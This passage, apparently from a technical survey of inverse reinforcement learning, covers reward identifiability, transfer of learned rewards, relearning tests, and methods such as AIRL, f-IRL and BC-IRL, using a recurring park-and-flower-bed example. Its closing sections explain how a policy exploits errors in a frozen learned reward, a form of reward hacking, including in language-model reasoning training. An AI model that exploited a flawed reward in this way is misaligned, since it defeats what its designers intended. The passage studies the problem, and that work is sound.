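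This guarantee is useful to someone adding hints, but it limits IRL, because the gardener would drive the same way under the true reward and under every shaped version of it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, counted how much freedom remains when the demonstrator is soft and the observer knows the policy π exactly. Choose any value v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then produces both that policy and those values:

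f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(s′)

Here λ is the weight on entropy, written ε in the formulas above. In a park with 100 squares and four possible moves from each, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The gardener's policy supplies only three independent numbers per square, because the four probabilities add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one value per square. Chen and colleagues' method, LFIRL, fills these in by convention.

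Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the analysis to other kinds of data. They assumed unlimited data that exactly fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. In the comparisons below, a person is more likely to pick the better of two trajectories when the difference in their returns is larger.

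| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Trajectories of an optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states visited, and nearly everything in the states never visited |
| Trajectories of a soft demonstrator | Potential-based shaping, the split of reward among an action's possible outcomes, and moves out of reach from the start |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and moves out of reach from the start |
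| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Only moves that cannot happen |

The noise helps here because how often someone picks the worse trajectory is evidence of how much worse it is. A person who never made a mistake would provide only a ranking. The last row depends heavily on people making exactly the assumed kind of mistake, so it is a bound on what comparisons could achieve rather than a forecast.

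Skalse and colleagues found that most of this ambiguity is harmless if engineers want only the best policy for the environment where they collected the data.

### When the park changes

At a fork, the command "left" takes a robot onto a path and "right" takes it onto a lawn. From either, "forward" takes it to a gate. The reward is 10 for arriving by the path and 4 for arriving over the lawn. We can shape this reward with a potential of 10 at the fork and on the path, 4 on the lawn and 0 at the gate, with no discounting.

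| Place and command | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fork, left | 0 | 0 |
| Fork, right | 0 | −6 |
| Path, forward | 10 | 0 |
| Lawn, forward | 4 | 0 |

Both rewards send the robot left. Suppose engineers then freeze the shaped reward and use it to train a new robot whose motors are wired the other way, so that "left" leads to the lawn. The robot should go right and earn 10. But the frozen reward still subtracts 6 for the command "right", so the robot goes left and earns 4. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) described the general problem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A shaped reward that depends on the state and action has each action's old destination built into it. Once an action leads somewhere else, the shaping terms no longer cancel.

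The reward would have stayed correct after the rewiring if the −6 had applied to arriving on the lawn instead of to the command. But a reward that depends on where the robot ends up can also go wrong when the odds of each outcome change. Suppose that a step on wet grass skids into the flower bed half the time. The true reward is −10 for a skid and 0 otherwise, an average of −5. A reward of −100 for a skid and +90 otherwise also averages −5, so it fits the gardener's driving equally well. When the grass dries and only one step in ten ends in a skid, the true reward averages −1 and the alternative averages +71. A robot trained on the alternative would then seek out the grass, even though the true reward still penalizes driving there.

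Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, we can pick any expected values for the second and find a reward that produces them while fitting the first perfectly. A real algorithm would be unlikely to choose −100 and +90. One designed to keep rewards small would choose −5 for both outcomes, which still makes the penalty for dry grass five times too large.

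Fu and colleagues proposed learning a reward that depends only on the current state. They proved that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical condition, then a state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour in one environment gives the right behaviour under any dynamics. However, such a reward can't represent a preference about the actions themselves, such as a dislike of sharp turns that tear the turf.

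### Flower beds that nobody crossed

A learned reward can contain weights that the demonstrations never affected. Suppose we return to the three routes, with the learned weight of about −0.83 per patch of grass, and add a second feature, the number of flower beds crossed. None of the recorded walkers crosses a bed, and what the algorithm learns from this depends on whether they could have crossed one.

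Suppose first that a fence surrounds the beds. No route then crosses a bed, so the walkers' average and the model's average are both 0, and the gradient for the flower-bed weight is 0 too. The weight therefore keeps its initial value, whether the engineer set it to 0 or to 0.3. A penalty on large weights would pull it towards 0, but the demonstrations give no evidence that 0 is correct. If the reward function were a neural network, its value for flower beds would depend on what the network had learned about other squares, and on whether it represented tulips similarly to grass.

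Now suppose there is no fence, and a fourth route avoids the grass but crosses one flower bed. The walkers never take it. With the grass weight at −0.83 and the flower weight at 0, the model predicts that they will take it 38% of the time. The gradient is therefore −0.38, and the flower weight keeps falling, as the grass weight would for walkers who never touched grass. With the grass weight held fixed and steps of the same size as before, the flower weight reaches about −4 after 100 steps and about −9 after 10,000. The walkers' behaviour determines the sign of the weight, but its size depends on when the engineer stops. A robot using the reward learned after 100 steps would cross the flowers to avoid five patches of grass, while one using the reward learned after 10,000 steps would cross them only to avoid at least eleven.

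The recordings are identical in the two cases. If engineers freeze the reward while the fence is up, flower beds will still have their starting value when the fence comes down. If that value is 0, a robot trained on the reward will drive through the tulips whenever that means crossing even one fewer patch of grass. The same problem occurs in methods that sample from the current policy when the policy never tries an unfenced route.

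Skalse and colleagues showed that places an optimal demonstrator could reach but never visits can also have almost any reward, provided that the penalty for getting there is large enough to keep the demonstrator's own route the best. For example, a reward of 1,000 for reaching the bandstand behind the flower beds, combined with a penalty of 1,001 for stepping into the beds, fits every recording. If someone then opens a side gate that gives access to the bandstand without crossing the beds, a robot with this reward function will go straight there.

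### When the assumption about the demonstrator is wrong

All these results take the link between reward and behaviour as known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if an observer has to infer that link as well. They call it a planner, meaning a function that turns a reward into a policy, with all the person's biases and mistakes included. The observer knows the policy and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it. If the gardener never drives over the flowers, each of these explanations fits:

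- The gardener wants to protect the flowers and drives well.
- The gardener wants to flatten the flowers and always does the opposite of what would achieve that.
- The gardener wants nothing and drives by habit.
- The gardener wants to make exactly the observed moves, each for its own sake.

In fact any reward fits, given a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann drew on an earlier theorem to show how costly this could be. Whatever policy an agent follows, some reward that the observer can't rule out gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. (Regret is the true reward lost by not following the best policy.)

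The usual solution to such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the gardener's behaviour, and the explanation that the gardener acts from habit contains little else, so it is close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the flower-hating gardener is about as simple as the flower-loving one. They also argued, but did not prove, that a sensible account of a real person is longer than the empty ones, because it has to include details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. Watching the gardener in more parks may not help, because someone who always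 does the opposite of what they want will do so in every park.

Some assumption about people therefore has to come from outside the recordings. A simple one may be enough. Assuming that the gardener usually does better than chance, for example, rules out the reversed explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and point out that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want.

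A more practical worry is that the assumed model of the demonstrator may be reasonable but slightly wrong. In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) asks whether a small error in this model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse expects some error in the model to always remain, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because a complete model would require answers to many of the main questions of psychology.

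How much a wrong model of the demonstrator distorts the inferred reward depends on the kind of error. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, summarise an earlier proof by Skalse and Abate. An algorithm that assumes a soft demonstrator will, with enough data, find the right optimal policies only if the real demonstrator takes optimal actions more often than any others. A gardener's shaky hands therefore do little harm. But if the remote control lags, so that the gardener clips the same corner of the lawn on most crossings, the algorithm will infer that the gardener likes to clip it, and more recordings will only strengthen that conclusion. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite a result by Hong and colleagues that, for continuous actions such as steering angles, arbitrarily small errors in the model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred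 reward.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same throughout the recordings, but a gardener's policy changes during the first week with the remote control. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a demonstrator who learned by trial and error on a small grid. There were 25 candidate rewards, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. After 181 trajectories, an observer who assumed a fixed policy gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. An observer who allowed for learning but got one of its parameters wrong usually did much better, often reaching 20% or more. The earliest trajectories most misled the observer who assumed a fixed policy, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

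An observer with the right model can learn more from a beginner than from an expert. In Giles and Chan's simplest example, one action produces an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the results are swapped. If swaps happen half the time, the choice of action makes no difference, and an expert's choices contain no information about which fruit the expert likes. But a beginner who tends to repeat an action after it produces an apple probably likes apples.

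They then shaped one reward in three different ways, giving four candidates that all produce the same behaviour in a soft demonstrator with a fixed policy. As the theory predicts, watching that demonstrator gave the observer no information about which candidate was the true reward. When the observer watched a learner whose choices were fairly consistent, it became almost certain of the true reward within 500 trajectories. This was possible because shaping changes when rewards arrive, and a learner reacts to them as they arrive. But the observer also knew the learning rule and the learner's starting estimates, which helped it greatly. In the grid experiment, however, a demonstrator with a fixed policy was more informative than a learner when both made fewer random choices.

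Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, looked for guarantees that don't depend on a particular learning rule. They first assumed only that the learner's average regret per step shrinks to zero. In the simplest case, with a single state, an observer who always guesses that the learner's latest action is the best one has a total regret that exceeds the bound on the learner's by at most 1. But for every method of estimating the sizes of the rewards, there is some learner of this type for whom the total error grows in proportion to time. So an observer who knows only that the gardener prefers the path has no basis for choosing between the lawn and the flower bed if the path closes.

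Recovering rewards was more successful with learners who settle into soft behaviour with a known amount of noise. The observer counts how often the learner takes each action and infers the rewards that would produce those frequencies. This recovers the sizes of the rewards as well, once a convention fixes their total.

### What later data could settle

New recordings can remove much of this ambiguity if people make them in the right conditions and engineers refit the reward. Taking down the fence and recording the walkers for another month would show whether they avoid the flower beds. If they always did, the size of the weight would still be uncertain. Recordings from dry days would rule out a reward of +90 for not skidding.

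Resolving the ambiguity from shaping requires demonstrations under changed conditions. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover a soft demonstrator's reward up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. Their formula has different unknown values v(s) in each environment, but it must give the same reward in both. With 100 squares and four moves, equating the two rewards gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns. In the example of the fork, someone steering both robots would choose "left" with one and "right" with the other, and a reward that always subtracts 6 for "right" can't explain both choices.

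*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to two experts with the same reward and calls the required difference between their environments "value-distinguishing".

The condition in that 2022 paper does not always hold. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how identification fails. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward, the observer can't tell that reward from the true one. This always happens when two parks have the same layout and the same discount factor.

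The leftover constant is harmless in Cao and colleagues' setting, where the process never ends, but it can matter when a task ends, as the delivery robot's does at the east gate. Adding 5 to the reward for every move would raise the return of the path from 9.03 to 29.5, but driving up and down forever would then earn 40, so the robot would never deliver anything.

Another response is to keep every reward that fits the demonstrations and narrow the set as new data arrive. An agent can then be cautious where the remaining rewards disagree. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* began from such a set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build one from several imperfect demonstrators. For each person, someone declares an upper limit on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best. A reward stays in the set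 only if, measured by that reward, every person's shortfall is within their limit.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and the set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator does enough new things well enough. Suppose that earlier demonstrators covered 20 combinations of square and move, and that the new one spends 40% of the time on others. If rewards are scaled to add up to 1 across all combinations, the set is certain to shrink when the new demonstrator's declared limit is below 0.4/20 = 0.02. With enough variety among demonstrators, the set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would give, even if none of them is nearly perfect. A reward that is equal everywhere always stays in the set, so engineers still need a rule for choosing from it. The guarantees also fail if the declared limits are too strict, and engineers can't tell from the recordings alone whether they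 are.

Preferences that change over time make the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations much larger. If the gardener's reward can differ from hour to hour, each hour adds its own 100 free numbers. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) either choose the reward that changes least often, which an efficient algorithm can find exactly, or look for one that needs few features. Both methods give a usable answer, but they assume the gardener's preferences are that simple.

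More demonstrations of the same kind can't separate what people want from how they fall short of it. Schwarzer and colleagues instead use examples of behaviour for which the true reward is already known. They train a network to infer the reward directly from behaviour, without a model of how people choose. The behaviour can be clumsy, or even a gesture that isn't an attempt at the task. With enough examples, and under some technical conditions, the network's output approaches the average of all the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. In simulated robot-arm tasks, the network inferred rewards efficiently from a wide variety of poor demonstrations.

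The method could learn a sensible weight for fenced flower beds if people in the training examples had usually wanted to protect flowers. But the guarantee requires the new demonstrator and task to come from the same distribution as the examples. Someone also has to know the true rewards in those examples. Where no formula for them exists, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that people could label goals, rewards or preferences by hand. The normative assumptions then come from those people.

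## Reusing a learned reward to train a new policy

Reward pretraining keeps the learned reward and discards any policy trained alongside it. Most IRL experiments, however, test that policy by checking whether it behaves like the demonstrator. A good result doesn't show that the reward can train a new policy. Researchers test this by freezing the reward, training a randomly initialized policy on it, and scoring that policy by the true reward. This test, called relearning, has exposed failures in rewards that looked successful with the original policy.

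### What the last reward leaves out

In the alternating loop, the policy trains only briefly on each version of the reward before the next one replaces it. The policy's parameters accumulate the effects of all these versions, but saving the reward at the end keeps only the last one.

In the GAIL example, walkers take three routes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose we add a fourth route, through a flower bed, that no walker takes. For each route, the ideal discriminator outputs the walkers' share divided by the sum of the walkers' and the policy's shares.

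| Route | Walkers | Starting policy | Discriminator at the start | Final policy | Discriminator at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grass | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| One patch | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Two patches | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Flower bed | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

The first reward penalises the flower route heavily, so the policy soon drops it. The training data then contains no flower crossings, from either the walkers or the policy. Later updates use only the other three routes, but they can still shift the network's output for the flower route in either direction. Suppose it ends at 0.6. The frozen reward, the logarithm of that output, is then −0.51 for the flower route and −0.69 for the others. The original policy still avoids the flowers because it no longer tries that route. A new policy starts by trying all four routes, so it will learn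 to cross the flowers, where the reward is highest.

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* that when training alternates between the reward and the policy, nothing guarantees that the final reward can train another policy. Older methods, which trained a policy to completion on every version of the reward, offered some protection against this.

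### Longer training, better policy, worse reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that rewards learned from comparisons can also fail when reused to train a new policy. They can fail even though the old comparisons stay in the dataset and, in theory, comparisons determine the reward more fully than demonstrations do.

McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for effort. A simulated judge compared pairs of 50-step clips and usually preferred the one with the higher true reward. Each run used 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. Between rounds, they used the latest learned reward to train the policy that produced the clips. They varied only the length of this training, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. They learned ten rewards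 at each setting, froze them, and trained five new policies on each.

With more training, the original policy earned a higher true return, but the relearned policies earned a lower one. Choosing a reward by the original policy's return alone would therefore have selected the worst one for reuse.

After 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, while the clips from the 1-million-step runs covered a wide range of quality. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that this difference explains the harm from longer training, because a new policy starts by moving at random and the reward from the longer runs had few examples of how to get from there to running well. In a small grid world, however, longer training did no significant harm to relearned policies, even though the learned reward moved away from the true one by a standard measure of distance between rewards.

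A different failure appeared in a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward favoured staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly did so, which left few clips of the outside room, and a single reward network sometimes mistakenly gave squares there a high reward. Some relearned policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

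McKinney and colleagues then averaged the outputs of five networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the comparisons. All the relearned policies did at least as well as the originals. The networks tend to make different mistakes where they have little data, so averaging shrinks the false peaks in the learned reward. If the networks' errors were independent and had a typical size of 5, the average would have a typical error of about 2.2. The benefit appeared only in relearning, as the original policies performed about the same with one network as with five.

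Both environments have simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues caution that neither shorter training nor averaging may help in larger problems.

### A reward that failed on its own task

Glazer and colleagues ran a relearning test on rewards learned from demonstrations. They divide the reward into a task-specific part and a common-sense part. The task-specific part covers goals such as getting a drawer closed, and they assume that engineers can write it by hand. The algorithm has to learn the common-sense reward, which covers how to behave during any task, such as handling fragile objects gently.

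For a simulated robot arm, they designed two simple common-sense rewards, one favouring a gripper speed of about 0.8 and the other an action size of about 3. They trained expert agents on the true rewards, recorded 60,000 trajectories of one task, reaching past a wall, and ran an adversarial IRL loop on them. The policy in the loop learned the right speed or action size. They then froze the learned reward and trained a new agent on the same task and target position. It completed the task every time, but without matching the expert's speed or action size. Two other tasks gave similar results. For speed, the correlation between the learned and true common-sense rewards was only 0.18.

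Demonstrations with five different target positions helped, but only within the same task. New agents reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed on that task with new targets, and 20% to 50% on other tasks. The reward may have had no effect on the other tasks, since in a later experiment an agent trained without any common-sense reward still moved at about 40% of the desired speed.

That experiment used six tasks with five targets each. All the tasks shared one common-sense reward network, and each had its own policy. Glazer and colleagues then froze the network and trained a new agent on a task that none of the demonstrations covered.

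| Agent's reward on the new task | Average speed | Task success | Average action size | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True task and common-sense rewards | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Task reward and learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |

The correlation with the true reward was now 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. Both figures are from an unseen task, which makes the improvement on 0.18 more impressive. A quirk of one task, such as the usual position of the wall, can distinguish an expert from a policy in that task but is little use in the other five. The shared network therefore has to rely on what the experts have in common. This resembles Cao and colleagues' result that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can identify a reward.

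The method requires experts who share the same common-sense reward and engineers who can write a correct task reward for each expert. When Glazer and colleagues instead had a multi-task algorithm learn the whole reward, the agent completed the new task only about two-thirds of the time, even with demonstrations of that task.

### Adversarial IRL: separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues gave the discriminator in adversarial IRL (AIRL) this form:

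D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the current policy's probability of the action, which the engineer can calculate, and f is the network to be learned. In the park, once the policy takes the walkers' three routes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the discriminator should again output 0.5 for each. It does so if f equals the logarithms of those probabilities, which are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. GAIL's reward is then the same on all three routes, but f still ranks them. The fourth route is still a problem because neither the walkers nor the final policy takes it, so no data constrain f there.

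When a task has many steps, f has another fault. Like CoPT-AIL's starting reward, it is a shaped reward, so it can fail as the rewired robot's did. Fu and colleagues therefore built f from two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network h acts as a potential and captures the shaping term. The network g depends only on the state, and engineers keep it for reuse. If the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and training reaches its optimum, then g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to an added constant.

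The proof also needs the technical condition mentioned earlier, which concerns how the states connect. Suppose the park's squares are coloured like a chessboard and the robot has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, so it alternates between white and black. Adding 1 to the true reward on every white square and subtracting 1 on every black one changes the total for every route between the two gates by the same amount, so the altered reward fits the demonstrations as well as the true one does. If engineers later add a "wait" command, a robot trained on the altered reward can stand on a white square and collect the extra 1 at every step. The condition rules this out. It holds if the robot can already wait during the demonstrations and can get from any square to any other.

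Fu and colleagues tested AIRL by changing the environment after learning the reward. In random environments with 16 states, the version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal when the actions' outcomes changed. A version whose reward also depended on the action did only slightly better than random behaviour. In a maze where the opening moved from one side to the other, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently.

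Their hardest test used a four-legged robot called Ant. The demonstrator ran forwards on all four legs, but for the new policy they disabled and shrank two of them. Trained on the frozen AIRL reward, the new policy learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, with a return of 130.3. A policy trained on the true reward reached 315.5, and one copied over from GAIL scored −58.8. So the learned reward captured the goal of moving forwards, but training on it gave less than half the return of training on the true reward.

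The state-only restriction is a disadvantage when the true reward depends on actions. In imitating HalfCheetah with no change of environment, the state-only version scored 891.9, against 1,839.8 for the unrestricted one. HalfCheetah's penalty for effort may explain some of the gap. The restriction would also rule out Glazer and colleagues' reward, which is based on action size. Their version of AIRL did not use the restriction, so its single-task failure is not evidence against the state-only design.

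AIRL can also be hard to get working. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, rebuilt it with a different policy-training algorithm. Even after extensive tuning, their version reached at most 19% of the demonstrator's return on four simulated robots. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how the policy-training algorithm and the environment affect whether AIRL yields a transferable reward, and proposes a hybrid of two policy-training algorithms.

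### f-IRL: a reward that stops changing

Ni and colleagues call the reward in methods like GAIL non-stationary, because it keeps changing with the policy, and they argue that engineers can't use it to train a new policy. Their own method, f-IRL, aims for a stationary reward. It tries to make the policy visit each state as often as the demonstrator does, in three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
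2. Use a discriminator to estimate how much more or less often the demonstrator visits each state than the policy does.
3. Adjust a separate reward network, raising the reward along trajectories through states that the policy visits too rarely, relative to other trajectories.

The discriminator's output still becomes constant once the policy matches the demonstrator, but the reward network keeps its values because there is no error left to correct. The grass weight settled at −0.83 for the same reason.

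f-IRL needs only the states in the demonstrations, or even just a description of how often the agent should visit each state. Its formula for updating the reward assumes that each policy is optimal for the current reward, so short policy updates make it less accurate. Like AIRL, it can recover the true reward only if that reward depends on the state alone.

f-IRL learned a reward for each of four simulated robots from a single demonstration alone. New policies trained on these frozen rewards reached 82% to 102% of the demonstrator's return. Rewards from a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL worked nearly as well, with new policies reaching 79% to 96%.

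On the disabled Ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and maximum entropy IRL 145.5. Ni and colleagues list 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward, the same numbers as in Fu and colleagues' experiment. They probably took these from the earlier paper, so the small lead of f-IRL and maximum entropy IRL over AIRL means little. Their figure for the GAIL policy, −29.9, matches the earlier paper's result for the maze instead of the Ant. All three learned rewards led to less than half the score obtained with the true reward.

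### BC-IRL: judging a reward by the policy it trains

A reward can pass a relearning test from the demonstrator's starting points and fail from others. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, argue that maximum entropy methods encourage this, because they mainly learn to give high rewards close to the demonstrations. BC-IRL changes the reward in whatever way makes the policy trained on it act more like the demonstrator:

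1. Update the policy slightly so that it earns more of the current reward.
2. Compare the updated policy's actions with the demonstrator's in the recorded states.
3. Calculate how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and hence the mismatch in actions. Change the reward in the direction that reduces the mismatch.

Suppose the updated policy still turns right at a fork where the gardener turned left. The algorithm works out which squares' rewards, if raised or lowered, would have moved the policy closer to turning left. These can include squares the gardener never visited, because the policy explores the park as it trains. The third step works only if the engineer can differentiate the policy update with respect to the reward, which excludes several popular training algorithms. The demonstrations also have to include the actions.

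Szot and colleagues first tested the method on a task in which a point moves across a plane to a goal in the centre, using four demonstrations. The table gives the final squared distance from the goal, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Policy trained in the loop | New policy, same starting area | New policy, new starting area |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
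| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |

Guided cost learning produced the best policy while the reward and policy were being trained together, but its reward was the worst for training a new policy. AIRL and f-IRL passed the relearning test from the old starting area but did much worse from the new one. The averages come from only three runs, and AIRL's result in the last column varied widely.

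AIRL's reward formed an X, with high values along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low values elsewhere, so a point that started between the arms got little indication of which way to go. But the centre of the X was still the goal, and with three times as much training the new policy reached it, ending at 0.08. This reward therefore favoured the right behaviour but was slow to learn from. The reward in the flower-bed example is worse, because more training would only make the policy take the wrong route more reliably.

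The second test used a robot arm reaching for targets. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, while the hardest test used a cube with sides of 0.55 metres, so only about 5% of the test targets lay in the original region. New policies trained on the frozen BC-IRL reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for AIRL. AIRL's original policy succeeded 38% of the time on the new targets without retraining, so its reward had no advantage over its policy there. In the original region, new policies trained on either reward almost always succeeded (100% and 96%).

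### Rewards learned from expert text

For a language model, the state is a prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the demonstrations are expert answers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a mathematical survey, set out how to apply IRL here. The policy maximises the learned reward minus a penalty, weighted by β (beta), for moving away from a reference model. For a given reward r, the best policy is

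π(answer | prompt) ∝ π_ref(answer | prompt) × exp(r / β)

This is the maximum entropy formula with a reference model added, and the algorithm again searches for the reward that makes the expert answers most probable. Supervised fine-tuning also makes those answers as probable as possible, but it doesn't require the policy to be the best one for some reward.

In practice, engineers train the reward model to score each expert answer above the current policy's answer to the same prompt, then train the policy on that reward. They alternate between these two steps. This is the usual method of learning from human comparisons, except that the expert's answer is always assumed to be better. Zeng and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that expert data are of high quality. It becomes harder to defend as the policy improves and some of its answers become as good as the expert's.

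They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. On a set of multi-turn questions, its average score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round of IRL and 6.60 after two. SPIN, which trains the policy directly on the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model, reached 6.16 and then fell to 3.29. The learned reward model also picked the better of two answers more often than the rewards implied by the fine-tuned and SPIN models. This is evidence that the learned reward contains useful information, but it doesn't show whether the reward could train a new policy, as a relearning test would.

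A reward model that only has to tell the expert from the policy can rely on writing style. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this when they adapted AIRL to step-by-step reasoning. They counted the policy's reasoning as a good example whenever it reached the same final answer as the expert. The bad examples were policy reasoning that reached a different answer and expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. The good and bad examples therefore both included text in the expert's style and the policy's.

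In a trial on school mathematics problems, the correlation between reward and correctness was 0.18 when the reward model only distinguished the expert's outputs from the policy's. It rose to 0.47 with answer matching and 0.54 with the added errors. The method doesn't need a separate answer checker, but if the expert's answers are right, matching them amounts to checking correctness. The method would be harder to apply to an essay or a conversation.

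Fanconi and colleagues also kept the 50 most recent batches of examples and trained the reward model on a mixture of them. This reduces the risk that the reward model no longer penalizes mistakes the policy has recently stopped making. The policy trained in the loop did better than supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and subject. Most of the large gains were in school mathematics.

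They then used the finished reward in other ways:

- **Choosing among answers.** A model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the reward selected one. This was more accurate than a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 percentage points.
- **Judging other models.** Rewards trained with two other language models, on three subjects, also helped to choose among answers from a model they hadn't trained with. Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 points.
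- **Finding mistakes.** After the researchers inserted one error into a correct solution, the sharpest fall in the reward often came close to it. The best reward model located the error in 86.1% of cases, though chance alone would have given about 56%.

These uses are less demanding than relearning, because choosing among 16 answers can only return something the model would have written anyway, whereas a policy in training can move towards unusual text that the reward overrates. Problems of this kind appeared even while the reward model was still being updated. In some runs the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy. This happened more often when the reward model scored every token (a word or part of a word) than when it scored only the end of the answer. For one model on school mathematics, accuracy was 85.8% with only the end scored and 38.4% with every token scored, compared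 with 70.1% from supervised fine-tuning.

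## How a policy exploits a reward that no longer learns

A learned reward is most reliable in the kinds of situation that were common in its training data. Training a policy on it changes which situations come up, because the policy moves towards those with high learned reward, including those where that reward is too high. Because the reward is frozen, these errors remain throughout training.

### A small average error and a large loss

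Suppose the delivery robot can cross the park by the path, over the lawn or through the flower bed. Most crossings in the data are sensible, and only one in a thousand goes through the flower bed. The learned reward is exactly right for the path and the lawn.

| Route | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward | Error | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 60% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
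| Lawn | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower bed | 0.1% | −5 | 2 | 7 | 0.007 |

The mean absolute error on the data is 0.007, which is small for rewards that range from −5 to 1. But a policy that maximises the learned reward goes through the flower bed every time, because the learned reward for doing so is 2, the highest available. The true reward is −5, and the path would have earned 1, so the policy's regret is 6 per crossing. The average error on this policy's crossings is 7, a thousand times the error on the data, because the flower bed's share of crossings has risen from 0.1% to 100%.

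An ordinary test may miss the error. If engineers check the reward on 1,000 new crossings from the same source, there is a 37% chance that none of them goes through the flowers and the measured error is zero.

Optimisation also tends to find errors of this kind. If a hundred routes are all truly worth 1, and the learned reward has random errors with an average of zero and a typical size of 0.5, the highest-rated route will be overrated by about 1.25 on average. The overrating grows with the number of routes.

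Training then does nothing to correct the error. The robot may cross the flower bed ten thousand times, and each crossing counts as a success because its learned reward is 2. The mistake would soon disappear if the gardener scored even a few of those crossings and engineers refitted the reward, but nobody does this when the reward is frozen.

### How low the error has to be

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a low error on the data guarantees a good policy. They express the average error as a fraction of the true reward's range, which is 6 in the park, so an error of 0.007 becomes 0.12%. They also rescale regret so that it is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst possible policy, such as always driving through the flowers.

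They call a data distribution safe, for a given error ε and a given limit L on regret, if every reward function with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. This definition is strict because a single bad reward function within the error limit makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely a learning algorithm is to produce it.

The paper's first theorem shows that a low enough error guarantees low regret if the data give every action in every state some positive probability. In the park example, the learned reward has to overrate the flower bed by at least 6 to make it look as good as the path. Flower-bed crossings are a thousandth of the data, so this adds at least 0.006 to the average error. Underrating the path instead would add far more, because the path makes up 60% of the data. Any reward with an average error below 0.006 therefore keeps the robot out of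 the flowers.

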